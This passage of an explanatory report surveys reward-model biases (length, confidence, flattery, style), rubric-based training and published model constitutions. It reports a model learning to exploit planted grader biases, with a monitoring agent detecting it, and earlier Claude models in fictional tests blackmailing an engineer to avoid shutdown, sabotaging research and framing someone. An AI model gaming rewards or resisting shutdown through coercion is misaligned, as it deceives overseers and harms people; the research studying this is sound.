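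To see whether this was a general pattern, the team used psychologists' lists of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "relationships", which concern ties with other people. Across 27 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In another 27 versions, which asked about the worst thing ever, these differences reversed. The differences were of medium size. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

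The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone had made reward models from them, both in the base models and in versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. The team also compared the probabilities that 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models gave to "Freedom" and "Love". Llama leaned towards "Freedom" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

The ten reward models came from various developers, who had used different data. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed as each model moved towards the other. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, without having closed.

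They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma, still differed from both the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

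Limiting answers to one word makes it possible to test every answer, but the test is narrow. Few people ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word, and a model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might still give a higher score to a warm paragraph than to a self-reliant one. Christian and colleagues report that the earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers, but only up to nine tokens. They also infer the effect on chatbots from the top-scoring words. Still, the experiment with identical data isolates the starting model as the cause. Two companies could give the same raters the same instructions and end up with different objectives because they started from different models.

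### Length, confidence, flattery and style

Other biases concern how an answer is written. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of a standard ranking and one older. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer ones preferred it less often. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the familiar preference for long answers, and had apparently overcorrected.

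The team found several other biases.

- Confidence: adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one.
- Position: in multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 2 to 28% with the place of the correct answer in the list.
- Flattery: the team took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.
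- Style: scores rose or fell with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had some of 0.2 to 0.4.

Fein and colleagues could partly correct the simpler biases without retraining. To correct for length, they recorded the reward model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for padded and for concise answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p that stands for length. They then removed that direction from the activity h for each new answer before the model computed its score:

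corrected h = h − (p · h) · p

The equivalent corrections for confidence and position also reduced those biases, and accuracy on a general test stayed close to the original 70%. The method failed for flattery, because any correction that made the models agree less with users who were wrong either made them agree less with users who were right too or had other drawbacks.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with one of the same reward models and a penalty for length:

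reward = score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

They used three values of λ, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Largest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

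The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. A model penalized for length drops them, and the reward model already gives higher scores to answers that express less doubt. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success.

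Developers usually check such a correction on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can show whether a bias has gone or moved, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the language model finds during training, and these may not be in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models for which the test results are identical but the outcomes of training range from success to harm. None of 30 published works on correcting these biases reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved. The remedy is to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select the best of many answers, and then measure several biases at once, although this misses any bias that nobody has thought to measure.

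### Rubrics

A rubric states what the score should depend on, so a reward model doesn't have to learn it from comparisons. For example, if a parent asks a chatbot about a toddler's fever, a doctor might write four criteria for the answer.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need urgent care | 5 |
| Asks how long the fever has lasted | 2 |
| Explains how to keep the child comfortable | 2 |
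| Uses plain language | 1 |

A language model acting as grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of points earned. An answer that meets all but the first gets 0.5. The doctor can see which criterion the answer missed and dispute the five points assigned to it, which would not be possible with only an overall score of 0.5. Partial credit also gives the learner more information than a good-or-bad verdict. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning where there is no verifiable reward, as in creative writing or medical advice. But the designer still chooses the criteria and their weights, and leaving something out of the list has the same effect as leaving it out of any other reward.

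The grader has biases of its own. To study them, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader. They trained a small Qwen model with

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 · bonus

where the bonus was 1 if the answer had some irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The feature was a set of favoured words, a particular layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

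It did so in six of eight combinations of bias and task. The timing depended on how the feature related to good answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Training step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
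| Medical advice | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise was rare in good answers, so ordinary training discouraged it and the model took much longer to learn to exploit the bias toward it. The model never began to exploit the bias in the two remaining combinations, which were blessings in instruction following and layout in medical advice. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced those features too rarely for training to reinforce them.

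Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the layout, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Exploiting the grader's bias also made the model worse at its task. On a test of medical advice, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary rubric score, but only 36.1 when the grader also favoured self-praise. The rubric was the same in both cases, so careful criteria did not protect against a faulty grader. The researchers chose the size of the bonus, so the experiment can't show how often real graders have biases this strong. The ordinary score also came from a language model, which may have had biases of its own that nobody recorded.

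An AI agent that read the training logs, without access to the separate scores, detected the exploitation in all six cases. Its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, since an answer full of self-praise may not look suspicious until it is compared with earlier ones.

### Published statements of intended behaviour

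A rubric usually covers one task or one prompt. Some companies also publish general statements of how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character it wants its model, Claude, to have. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out rules for its models, including whose instructions take priority when they conflict. These documents make designers' views much easier to examine. Anyone can read a sentence in a constitution and object to it, whereas researchers discovered the preference for "Love" or "Freedom" only by scoring a whole vocabulary.

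Publishing the views does not make them widely shared. Ali and colleagues warn that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Halpern and colleagues add that someone still has to combine people's principles into one document and decide what happens when the principles conflict.

One answer is to let the public write the document. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did about as well in language and mathematics. The organisers still chose whom to invite and how to turn the votes into a text.

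A developer has to get a model to act on written principles, whoever writes them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this at Anthropic. In fictional tests, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when the model acted on its own with software tools in the tests, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

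The obvious remedy was to train on examples of the assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three tests.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
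| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's reward model was even less effective, and Kutasov and colleagues believe this model was also a poor judge of such situations. Adding reasons to the answers made a large difference.

The advice data, in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, even though it had about a twenty-eighth of the text and was much less like the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

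This is good evidence that training on principles generalises better than training on specific cases, but the comparison is not clean, because the advice examples differed from the others in quality as well as in kind. In the last step of making them, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so advice about dilemmas helped little unless the answers were also very good. Kutasov and colleagues recommend combining principles with examples.

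They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Together these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution does not directly mention such tests. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

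In this method, the public constitution shapes the model through a large amount of unpublished text. Claude wrote the dilemmas, the advice and the revisions, so its own interpretation of the constitution became part of the training. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward elsewhere in its training, and they list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.
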